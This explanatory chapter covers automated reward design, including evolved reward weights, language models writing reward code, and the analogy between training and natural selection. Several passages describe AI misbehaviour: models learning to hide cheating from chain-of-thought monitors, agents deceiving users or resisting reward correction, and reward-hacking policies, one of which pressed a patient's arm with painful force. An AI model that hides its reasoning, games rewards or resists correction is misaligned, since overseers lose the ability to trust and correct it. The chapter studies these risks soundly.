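Companies base these revisions on much more than a single score, including pass rates, user ratings, written reasoning and the impressions of people who have talked to the model. However, the outer loop can make this evidence less reliable, even if the grader never has access to it. If a company discards every training run in which the chain of thought mentions cheating, it will keep the runs in which models don't cheat and also those in which models cheat without mentioning it. Penalizing each attempt that mentions cheating would also favor models that hide it, but the effect would be far stronger because the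 penalty would act on millions of responses instead of a handful of runs.

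## Evolutionary and gradient search for reward functions

Developers of language models rely on people's judgement to revise rewards. A program can run the outer loop instead if it has a fitness measure to rank the trained policies.

Singh and colleagues did this for Hungry-Thirsty by working through a list of candidates, which is feasible for a reward made of four numbers but not for one with many more. With nine possible values for each number, four numbers give 6,561 reward functions and ten give about 3.5 billion. Later researchers looked for methods that use earlier results to choose what to try next, so that they train agents on only a small share of the candidates.

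### Evolving reward programs

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming to search for reward functions written as small programs. Genetic programming scores a population of programs and produces the next generation by altering and recombining the best ones. Each program could combine the variables he gave it in any way. He tested the method in Hungry-Thirsty, with the same fitness measure as Singh and colleagues.

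With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved program beat the best reward function from the exhaustive search. Niekum explains that the exhaustive search tried only a fixed set of values, while evolution could refine them. When he added the agent's position as an input, the search was slower for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward function. Adding up to four variables containing only random numbers slowed the search relatively little. These were early results in one small gridworld, and he did not report how much computing they took.

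### Tuning reward weights for robots

Researchers at Google applied automated search to a practical problem, steering a robot through an office building. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, wrote the terms of the reward by hand and let a program choose the weights. In one task the robot had to drive to a goal, and the fitness was how often it arrived. In the other it had to follow a path, and the fitness was the share of waypoints it reached. The search found these rewards:

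| Event or quantity | Driving to a goal | Following a path |
|---|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint | −0.333 | −0.910 |
| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Turning, per unit of angular speed | −0.153 | Not used |
| Each metre from the nearest obstacle | 0.671 | Not used |
| Being within about 0.53 m of an obstacle | Not used | −4.769 |
| Reaching the goal | 16.081 | Not used |

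An engineer would be unlikely to choose the collision penalty in the first column, which is about a quarter of the penalty for a single time step of a fifth of a second. The fitness counted arrivals and had no separate term for collisions, so a larger collision penalty would have raised fitness only if it helped the robot arrive. The reward for keeping away from obstacles may already have prevented most collisions.

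The program then kept the reward fixed and searched for the best layer sizes for the neural networks. This time it used each candidate's return under the reward from the first search as its fitness, so any fault in that reward would have carried over into the second search.

The process trained 1,000 agents for 5 million steps each, 100 at a time, and took 12 days. In three simulated buildings not used in training, the path-following policy succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a policy trained on a hand-tuned reward. The policy for driving to a goal succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86.5% with a hand-tuned reward. In their summary, Chiang and colleagues report larger gains of 23% and 26% because they compare the new policies with other navigation methods. The gains over hand-tuning include the effect of the better networks. On a real robot, the path-following policy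 completed an 80-metre route three times without a collision.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of the reward more clearly. They worked with simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, whose standard rewards are weighted sums of progress, effort, impacts and staying alive. One search changed only these three or four weights and kept the learning algorithm's default settings. For comparison, another search tuned those settings and kept the reward fixed.

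Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, so it took about ten times as long as a single training run. With one learning algorithm, tuning the reward worked better than tuning the algorithm's settings on all four tasks, and with another it did so on two. The largest gain, 489%, was in how far the humanoid travelled. Booth and colleagues found that the best reward depends on the algorithm's settings, which suggests tuning both together. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), a survey, describes later work that does this.

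Faust and colleagues tried two kinds of fitness: a simple measurement, such as distance or height, and the return under the standard reward. Changing a reward's weights can raise the return under the original weights because the new weights can guide the agent better early in training. Singh and colleagues' optimal reward can differ from fitness for the same reason.

The choice of fitness measure changed how the humanoid learned to stand up from the ground. With the standard return as fitness, the winning agent stood up fully but then fell and jumped up again in a loop. With height as fitness, it rose steadily to just above a kneeling position and stayed there. Most people would not call either behavior standing up, and someone had to watch the videos to discover the problem.

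A fitness measure, like a reward, can give too little information. Few humanoids reached a standing height of about 1.4 metres, and many got stuck between 0.4 and 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A score of 1 for standing and 0 for anything else would have treated all the stuck humanoids as equal failures, so the search could not have built on the better ones. Robot navigation avoided this problem because some goals were close by and easy to reach.

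### One generation of capture the flag

In both robot experiments, each candidate reward had its own training run. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents instead evolved their rewards while still learning to play. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take the flag from each other's base and bring it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

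Each agent had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. The designers chose the events and decided which ones would start with a positive reward and which with a negative one. The sizes started at random. Evolution could then change the sizes, along with settings such as the learning rate, and the fitness was the chance of winning. One generation works as follows:

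1. The system picks an agent at random, adds three others of roughly similar skill, and splits them into two teams. They play on a randomly generated map.
2. Each agent's table turns the events of the game into rewards, and the learning algorithm updates its policy to increase the return.
3. The system updates the agents' skill ratings based on who won. The rewards they collected make no difference to the ratings.
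4. At intervals, the system compares an agent with another one chosen at random. It uses their ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second.
5. If one agent is clearly worse, the system overwrites it with a copy of the better agent's policy, reward table and settings.
6. The system mutates the copy. Each inherited number has a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%.
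7. The new agent plays 1,000 games before the system can change it again.

The estimate in step 4 comes from the formula for chess ratings, with the difference doubled because each team has two copies:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−2(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

If agent i has a rating of 1,100 and agent j has 1,000, i's team should win about 76% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues say that copying happens when an agent's win probability is less than 70%, which would literally include two equally good agents. They probably mean that the better agent must have at least a 70% chance of winning, in which case i would replace j.

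Evolution is slow under these rules. If each of the 13 rewards has an independent 5% chance of changing, about half of all copies inherit all 13 unchanged. Each agent played about 450,000 games, enough for at most 450 rounds of mutation. Together, the 30 agents played for about 60 billion steps.

The search has two levels, which in simplified form are

Inner: π_w = arg max E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)] over policies π

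Outer: w* = arg max P(π_w's team wins) over reward tables w

Here ρₜ is the event at step t and w(ρₜ) is the reward the table gives for it. The inner level finds the best policy for a given table, and the outer level finds the table whose policy wins most often. The real system only approximates this, because it changes the table long before the policy is optimal. A copy also inherits a policy trained under earlier tables, so an agent's high win rate may come more from what its predecessors learned than from its current rewards.

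Agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, although AlphaZero had succeeded with such a reward. One likely reason is that beginners rarely capture a flag, so most of their games would end in draws. Agents rewarded with the game's own points did learn, but never became as good as strong human players. The full system clearly beat such players, although it also had a more elaborate memory than some of the agents it was compared with.

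The best comparison for judging what evolved rewards added is between two populations that differed only in their rewards. In a test with no opponents, agents trained on the game's own points collected 14 flags per match, and agents trained on evolved rewards collected 23. Agents that also had the more elaborate memory collected 37. So the evolved rewards helped considerably, at least in this test, but accounted for less than half of the total improvement.

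The rewards also changed as the agents improved. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag carried a lot of weight. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score roughly doubled. A program made these adjustments, which were similar to the changes OpenAI Five's designers made by hand to its teamwork rewards during training.

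### Following a gradient

An evolutionary search finds out that one reward led to better results than another, but not which of its numbers to change. A program can work this out if it can calculate how the reward affects the policy and how the policy affects the task metric. Let η be the numbers in the reward function and θ the parameters of the policy. The learner first improves its return under the current reward:

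θ′ = θ + α ∂J_in(θ, η)/∂θ

The program then changes the reward in the direction that would have made the updated policy do better on the task:

η′ = η + β (∂J_out/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η)

J_in is the expected return under the adjustable reward, J_out is the expected score on the task, and α and β are the step sizes. The last factor, ∂θ′/∂η, measures how a small change in the reward would have changed the learner's update.

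Suppose a learner can drink or wait, and only drinking leads to success, which scores 1. It drinks with probability σ(θ), where σ is the function used earlier for reward models, and drinking earns a reward of η. If θ is 0, the learner drinks half the time, and its update with α = 1 gives θ′ = 0.25η. If η is also 0, the update leaves the policy unchanged. But the success rate σ(θ′) rises at a rate of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 per unit of η, so the program increases η. The learner's next update makes drinking more likely, and the program has improved the reward without training a second learner for comparison.

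Zheng, Oh and Singh used this method in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. They added a learned reward to the original one and adjusted it throughout training, using the original return as the fitness. This improved performance on most, but not all, of the Atari and simulated robot tasks. The search took a single training run, whereas the earlier robot experiments needed hundreds.

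A gradient through one update gives a reward function no credit for benefits that appear much later. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng and colleagues therefore used the return over an agent's whole lifetime of many episodes as the outer objective. The learned rewards encouraged agents to explore first and then use what they had found. They also worked for different kinds of learners and in environments that behaved differently, though only in small demonstrations.

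If the learner never scores on the task, J_out stays at zero whatever the reward, so the gradient gives no guidance. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) combines a learned reward with exploration bonuses, which can help the learner reach its first success.

### Searching for the learning rule

Programs can also search for the learning algorithm while keeping the reward fixed. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved the formula for the error that a learner tries to reduce. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard principle behind Q-learning, when it started from scratch on simple tasks. Starting from an existing algorithm, it found two variants that also did well on Atari games.

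Oh and colleagues took this further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025). They trained a neural network to determine how agents should update their policies and predictions, using the experience of many agents in many environments. The resulting rule outperformed every existing rule on the standard Atari benchmark, and beat several leading algorithms on tasks that were not used in the search.

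These searches automated the design of learning rules, which people usually do by hand, but the environments still supplied the rewards. Better learning rules can therefore reduce the need for reward shaping without changing what the agent is trained to achieve. For example, a better algorithm will raise the Atari score faster even if that score is a poor measure of what people want.

### User feedback as the fitness

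David Silver and Richard Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes a more flexible source of rewards for agents that learn mainly from their own actions in the world. If a user asked an agent to help her get fitter, a neural network would build a reward from measurements such as her heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and her feedback would adjust how the network combines them. In the two-level objective, her satisfaction is the outer measure and the combination of measurements is the inner reward.

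Silver and Sutton argue that this could also make agents safer, because people could correct a reward once they saw it causing harm. In their example, signs of human concern would lead to a change in a paperclip-making agent's reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They accept that this would not guarantee perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes objected in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable agent could get good feedback by deceiving or manipulating the user, and might try to stop her if it expected her to change its reward. Correction works best while the agent is too weak to interfere with it or the faults are easy to see. The GPT-4o update partly supports the first part of the objection, since user feedback appears to have rewarded flattery without the model planning it, but the update is not evidence that a model would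 resist correction.

### Evolution without a fitness score

In every search so far, people chose the fitness measure, whether it was meals, distance, wins or a user's approval. In *The Reward Problem*, Google DeepMind researcher Mathewson (2024) argues that evolving rewards would only replace the question of where rewards come from with the question of where the fitness function came from. He expects rewards to keep coming from people, who would in any case judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent.

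*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates evolution without a central program that scores agents and selects the best ones. The agents are circles that look for food on a flat surface. They gain energy by eating and use it up by moving and staying alive. Agents are more likely to die when they are old or low on energy, and more likely to have a child when they have plenty of energy.

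Each agent learns from an inherited reward function,

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|

where n is the number of pieces of food it eats in a step and |a| is the strength of its movement. A child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of the two weights. It starts with an untrained policy, so it inherits what its parent found rewarding but nothing its parent learned. This is closer to biology than capture the flag, where the copies inherited both.

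Simulating ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. The weights started near zero, but by the end of all five runs, the weight for food was positive for nearly all agents and mostly above 4. If chance alone determined whether each run ended with a positive or negative weight, the probability of five positive results would be 1 in 32.

The reward for movement is harder to explain. It became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive reward, although it wastes energy, gets newborn agents to explore before they have found any food. The three-to-two split could also be due to chance. When the food periodically moved to another part of the surface, the movement reward was mostly negative in all five runs.

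Selection did not always produce sensible rewards. When the researchers added poisonous food, which takes energy away, most runs ended with a positive reward for eating it. Agents could survive this as long as they valued normal food more. Where food was very easy to get, the rewards hardly evolved, probably because agents with poor reward functions survived too.

The researchers still decided much in advance, including which two quantities an agent could find rewarding, how much energy food provided, and how energy affected births and deaths. When movement used twice as much energy, all ten test runs ended in extinction, so they chose a setting under which none did.

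The model therefore needs no fitness score, but its agents also have no task beyond surviving and reproducing. To evolve a reward for a cleaning robot this way, a designer would have to create a world in which robots that clean well have more offspring, so she would still be choosing what counts as fitness.

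## Language models that write reward code

The automated searches described so far mostly adjusted numbers in rewards whose terms people had chosen. A language model can also choose the terms, because it can read a description of the task and write the reward function as code. Since 2023, several research groups have put a language model in an outer loop that trains policies on the model's rewards and reports the results to the model.

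### One round of the loop

The model usually receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any reward function removed. It writes several candidate reward functions. A program checks that each one runs, trains a policy with each, and scores the policies. The program then returns the best candidate to the model, along with information about how training went, and the model writes new versions.

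*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one such round, in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors. The program trained one policy with each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The program kept only the reward function that produced the best policy. It then showed the model how the values of that function's terms, including those for reaching and pressing the button, had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised version.

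All eight candidates came from the same model with the same instructions, so someone who had asked for only one reward function could have received the 89% version or the useless one.

### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind the button-press run. In that version, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per round for five rounds. The researchers repeated the whole search five times for each task, so one task could take 400 training runs.

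In one of their examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Let d be the gap between the object's orientation and the target, and m the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. GPT-4's first reward function was

R = exp(−20d) + m

The second term is a mistake, since it rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. After several revisions, the function became

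R = 0.5 exp(−30d) + 0.3 exp(−10m) − 0.2P

GPT-4 had changed a constant in the first term, rewritten the second so that it shrinks with distance, and added a penalty P for spinning the object too fast. In the printed code, P is 0 up to a speed v of 0.5, jumps to 1 just above that, and then fades as exp(−5(v − 0.5)). At a speed of 1.5 it is below 0.01, so a very fast spin is barely penalized. An engineer reading the code might have asked for a correction, but the search ranks a reward function only by the policy it produces.

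GPT-4 received the value of each reward term at intervals during training, as well as the task score. The term values showed which terms the policy was improving on. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks and compared its rewards with those the benchmarks' designers had written. They report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% after adjusting for the tasks' different scales. The 83% appears to include ties, because it matches the 24 tasks on which they report results equal to or better than the human ones (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other).

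Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. But Eureka chose its rewards after hundreds of training runs, using the same measure that decided the comparison, while the human-written rewards came directly from the benchmarks. The result is good evidence that a model with a large training budget can improve on published rewards, but weaker evidence that it designs rewards better than a person with the same budget.

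On several tasks, the researchers also started Eureka's search from the human-written reward. The resulting rewards did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone, even when the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The mistakes that Booth's participants made in Hungry-Thirsty fit this explanation.

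### Selecting by human preference

Eureka needs a measure of success to rank its candidate reward functions. In a smaller experiment, Ma and colleagues instead had a person describe in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running. The final humanoid ran somewhat slower than one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, so ranking by speed would have put it second. But a large majority of 20 users preferred it, and its gait looked safer and more stable.

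*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) used people's preferences as the fitness measure throughout the search. The paper argues that anyone who could write a good formula for success at a task like driving could just as easily write a good reward function. In each round, ten evaluators each watched 20 pairs of video clips and chose the better behaviour in each pair. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and passed the evaluators' comments to GPT-4.

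REvolve also keeps more candidates than Eureka. It divides the reward functions into separate groups, and GPT-4 creates new ones by changing one term of a parent or combining the best terms of two parents. REvolve keeps a new function if its rating is at least the average for its group.

The researchers tested REvolve on driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. New evaluators then compared the best policies from each method. In driving, REvolve's policy had a rating of 1,575, compared with 1,499 for a version of Eureka with the same kind of human feedback, 1,397 for a policy trained on an expert's reward function, and 1,586 for a human driver. Under the usual Elo formula, the gap between REvolve and Eureka means evaluators would prefer REvolve's driving about 61% of the time.

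Hazra and colleagues also wrote a formula for success at each task and ran a version of REvolve that used it as the measure of fitness. The version guided by people scored higher, even on the formula. The written comments may explain this better than the preferences do, because the automatic version received only statistics instead of comments. The evidence is also limited, since the researchers ran each search only twice because each round of driving took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

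The best driving reward carried over only partly to new conditions. In a simulation with heavier traffic, policies trained on it lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 99 for Eureka's reward and 71 for the expert's. The human driver completed all 1,000.

### Six methods under the same conditions

By 2026, researchers had tested many variations on this loop, but with different models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under matched conditions. The paper compares six published methods on 21 simulated control tasks, most of them for robots. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except for CARD, a method that uses less compute and trained four.

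REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks, although here it ranked candidates by benchmark results instead of human preferences. RDA did best in the fourth group. It has no access to the benchmark score and asks a model to rate images of the policy in action. No other method consistently beat another.

The researchers then took 30 design choices, from earlier papers and their own ideas, and switched each one on in up to three of the methods. Only four clearly helped across nine tasks:

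- keeping the copy of the policy from the point in training when its return under its own reward was highest
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- letting the model see four turns of its earlier conversation

Advice on reward engineering had no clear effect, and neither did showing the model the simulator's source code. Dividing candidates into two separate groups didn't clearly help either, so REvolve's lead may not come from its groups. The list of four helpful choices may also be slightly too long, because with 30 tests and 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would make almost one useless choice, on average, look clearly helpful.

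The researchers then tried to build a better method out of simple parts, starting from RDA. They tested 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one beat RDA's success rate by about 21 percentage points. This method, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA. The model describes its idea before it writes the code, and the program keeps the copy of each policy with the highest return. The judging model sees the robot's measured state as well as images, and scores on a continuous scale. The current best reward stays in place until a new one beats it. A second version, ERA-S, is the same except that it uses the benchmark's own measures instead of the judging model's rating.

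ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and this order held when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. Excluding one task that every method solved, these two simple recipes between them had the best average on 13 of the remaining 20 tasks, and earlier methods had the best average on the other seven. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can achieve a lot, and they expect further search to improve on the recipes.

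### What later rounds add

Each round improved the policies less than the one before. The researchers think this is probably because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure.

They also measured how far each reward function was from the reference reward that came with the task. They used EPIC distance, which is 0 if two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. On the ten tasks from one suite, the generated rewards averaged about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of four methods and ten tasks, and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference didn't produce better policies. The search therefore found rewards that worked for the learner without rediscovering the designers' own, as the theory of optimal rewards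 allows.

Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts, and concluded that revision was indispensable. But in the BIRD results for Eureka with a total of 16 candidates, writing them all at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, a single round did worst. Revision may matter less now because newer models write better first drafts, but the BIRD researchers didn't test other models.

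### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies to check whether the scores reflected what people wanted. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked.

The clearest problem was in two tasks that require a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and all nine looked unnatural. Many of the humanoids flailed their limbs. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. So the reference reward was at least partly at fault, and several of the methods had used it to rank their candidates.

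On another task, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Both raters had helped write the paper and knew what the study was for. On clips they both rated, their naturalness ratings correlated at only 0.54, compared with 0.83 for completion. Disagreement is less of a concern for the humanoids, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. But those nine policies come from only two tasks, and unnatural-looking clips were less common elsewhere. Across all the tasks, the raters thought 75 clips showed a task largely or fully completed, and 11 of those (15%) looked unnatural.

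Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Measured against the benchmark score, Claude Opus 5 rated poor policies about as accurately as the human raters did, but its average error almost doubled on high-scoring policies, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable ratings as its policies improve.

### Choosing a reward without training a policy

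All of these methods fit the reward to a particular learner, a practice Knox and colleagues object to when people do it by hand. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method for settings where trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous. EARS trains no policies and never runs the simulator.

EARS has two stages. In the first, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about, drop anything the available data can't measure, and write the rest as short Python functions called features. For pandemic policy, the features might include the number of critically ill patients and the severity of the lockdown. The models also guess each feature's possible range over a whole episode.

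The second stage sets the weights. A program creates pairs of outcomes by drawing random values from those ranges, and a person or model says which is better. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier.

Suppose one outcome has 300 critical cases and 10 days of lockdown, and another has 100 cases and 40 days (the numbers are invented). If the judge prefers the second, avoiding 200 cases outweighs avoiding 30 days of lockdown, so each case counts for more than 0.15 days of lockdown. If the judge also prefers 300 cases and 10 days to 200 cases and 60 days, each case counts for less than 0.5 days. The program then looks for another pair whose ranking depends on which of the remaining possible weights is used, and repeats the process.

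The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two hidden reward functions for each. They gave a language model a description of what the hidden reward was meant to achieve, and the model either wrote a reward function directly or judged pairs of outcomes for EARS. The description came in two versions, one as detailed as a careful person might write and one more detailed. The scores below are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients with the hidden reward, where 1 is a perfect match.

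| Hidden reward | Realistic description: direct | Realistic description: EARS | Very detailed description: direct | Very detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for needless tightening | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
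| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, but each score is an average of only three runs and several of the differences are small. Its failures matter more to potential users. With the realistic description, its reward for the first pandemic task agreed with the hidden reward on only about 29% of pairs of episodes, while random guessing would agree on about half.

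When preferences came from the hidden reward instead of a language model, the score on that task rose to 0.73. This suggests that the features were adequate and that the language model's preferences reflected the wrong trade-offs. However, the 0.73 is probably too high, because applying the hidden reward to made-up outcomes required a translation, which the researchers fitted to the same 500 episodes they later used for scoring.

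Because EARS doesn't tune its reward to one algorithm's results, the reward should be less prone to the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. The researchers didn't train any policies on the finished rewards, so they haven't shown this. They say their aim is a reward that ranks behaviour correctly, not one that is easy to learn from, so a learner might still need shaping to make progress. It might also find a loophole, because the 500 test episodes came from policies trained on the hidden reward, and a policy trained on EARS's reward could behave in ways that none of those episodes include.

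### What people still do

Language models can now write a reward function and revise it based on the training results, while ordinary software runs the training and keeps the best candidate. Booth's participants did these steps by hand, trying about four reward functions in an hour. The automated loop tries 40 or more, but it needs a simulator in which training takes little compute.

Automating the choice of what counts as success has gone less well. Eureka takes its measure of success from the benchmark, and REvolve takes it from human evaluators. RDA and ERA-U use a model to do the scoring, and EARS uses one to decide the trade-offs, but a person still has to describe the task or the objective. In the BIRD experiments, the judging model scored some clips even though the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this and made new clips, and also found errors in the task descriptions.

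People also designed the search itself. While developing ERA-U, the researchers used their own judgement to choose which configuration to build on next, because the results of the leading candidates were too close to separate. Coding agents helped by writing some of the software and suggesting some of the hypotheses.

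## Does training resemble natural selection?

A learning algorithm has to turn the reward function into behaviour, whether a person, an evolutionary search or a language model chose it. The analogy between training and natural selection concerns this step. People who use it argue that natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, yet humans often pursue other things, so a system trained on a reward may also end up pursuing something else.

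### The argument

The analogy relies on inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an individual's genes spread, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The resulting people have goals of their own, and fitness is rarely one of them. Many use contraception, and few men go out of their way to donate sperm.
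3. Training resembles natural selection, because both repeatedly change a system according to how it scores on an outside measure.
4. Training on a reward may therefore produce a system that does not aim at that reward, and the difference may show only when its circumstances change.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) offers a cautious version of the analogy. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, although its designer did search. A learning algorithm is an optimizer, and the network it trains may also become one, with its own objective that no programmer wrote.

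One example is a program that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in every training maze, so the rewards can't favour one aim over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the program might head for either.

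Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only as an illustration. In a footnote, they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also point out that most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies far more heavily on the evolutionary analogy in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He calls human evolution the only known case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. One of his further arguments concerns timing. By his rough figures, human abilities rose over 50,000 years, and human behaviour still served reproductive fitness when farming began 40,000 years into that period. He argues that contraception and much other technology then arrived in a single burst, too fast for selection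 to respond.

The other step in Yudkowsky's argument is that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. A mistaken belief leads to failed predictions, which training can correct, but a goal that agrees with the reward in every training case causes no failures, so nothing corrects it. He concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new conditions better than its goals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, their main example is food. Selection gave people a taste for sugar, fat and salt, yet people often prefer ice cream to a higher-calorie mixture of bear fat, honey and salt, and some deliberately eat the artificial sweetener sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that what an AI is trained for has no reliable relationship to what it ends up wanting.

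### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument can support both weak and much stronger claims. The weak claim is that a system trained on a reward doesn't necessarily want that reward. One clear example would be enough to show this, and people are close to being such an example.

The strong claim is that a system trained by ordinary methods will predictably acquire goals that differ from the intended ones by enough to defeat its designers' purpose. The probability of this could vary with the learning algorithm, the reward and the training environments. A single species can't establish that probability, and it is also a poor guide if natural selection works differently from the training in question.

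Near misses, meaning goals that are close to the target but not the same, complicate both claims. Wanting your children to thrive is different from wanting to spread your genes, but for most of history the two led to much the same behaviour. *The Standard Analogy*, Zack M. Davis's fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, considers a future in which people could copy their minds onto computers. Someone who loved her family might then happily give up DNA altogether. A more capable system can bring about more situations in which two goals call for different actions, so a near miss that is harmless in a weak system might cause harm in a stronger one.

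It also isn't obvious that designers should want a system to aim at its reward. The boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward by circling a lagoon instead of finishing the race. *AGI Ruin* itself argues that a powerful system that wanted high ratings from people would have reason to deceive or replace them. A system that doesn't want its reward could therefore be better or worse than one that does, depending on what it wants instead.

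### Genes and parameters

The best-developed objection is to the third premise. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope (2022) argues that natural selection acted on genes, not directly on human values. Genes set up a learning process and the brain's reward circuits, and each person's values then formed through learning during their lifetime. Pope concludes that if someone already knows a person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings, knowing how that process and those circuits evolved doesn't help predict the person's values.

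Yudkowsky had described evolution similarly in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he wrote that genes build brains whose reward signals, such as a reward for eating fat, are closely connected to behaviour but only distantly to reproduction. The disagreement is over whether AI training resembles evolution or the learning driven by those reward signals.

| | Natural selection | Learning in a lifetime | Training a neural network |
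|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Connections in the brain | The model's parameters |
| How often | Once a generation | At least twice a second, on Pope's conservative guess | After each batch of data |
| What carries over | Genes | Whatever culture preserves | The trained parameters |

Pope thinks training resembles lifetime learning, because both change the system that does the thinking. He builds on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, in which Byrnes compares the genome to training code. He adds that researchers can study billions of people, each with slightly different reward circuits and experiences, whereas humans evolved only once, under conditions researchers know little about.

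He also argues that selection could not have made people aim at fitness. Selection can only favour a trait that varies, and no ancestral human had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did. On this view, the human case shows what happens when a learner can't represent the goal. A language model, by contrast, has read about its developers' goals before reinforcement learning begins, although it can understand a goal without adopting it.

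In a discussion of Pope's essay, Wei Dai suggested that evolution had settled for targets that were easy enough to hit and good enough for the time. It also had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one failure would end everything. Nora Belrose was more optimistic in her reply. She thinks evolution suggests that suitable goals should be easy to instil, because people easily learn to value things they get frequent feedback about within their lifetimes, such as food, sex and love.

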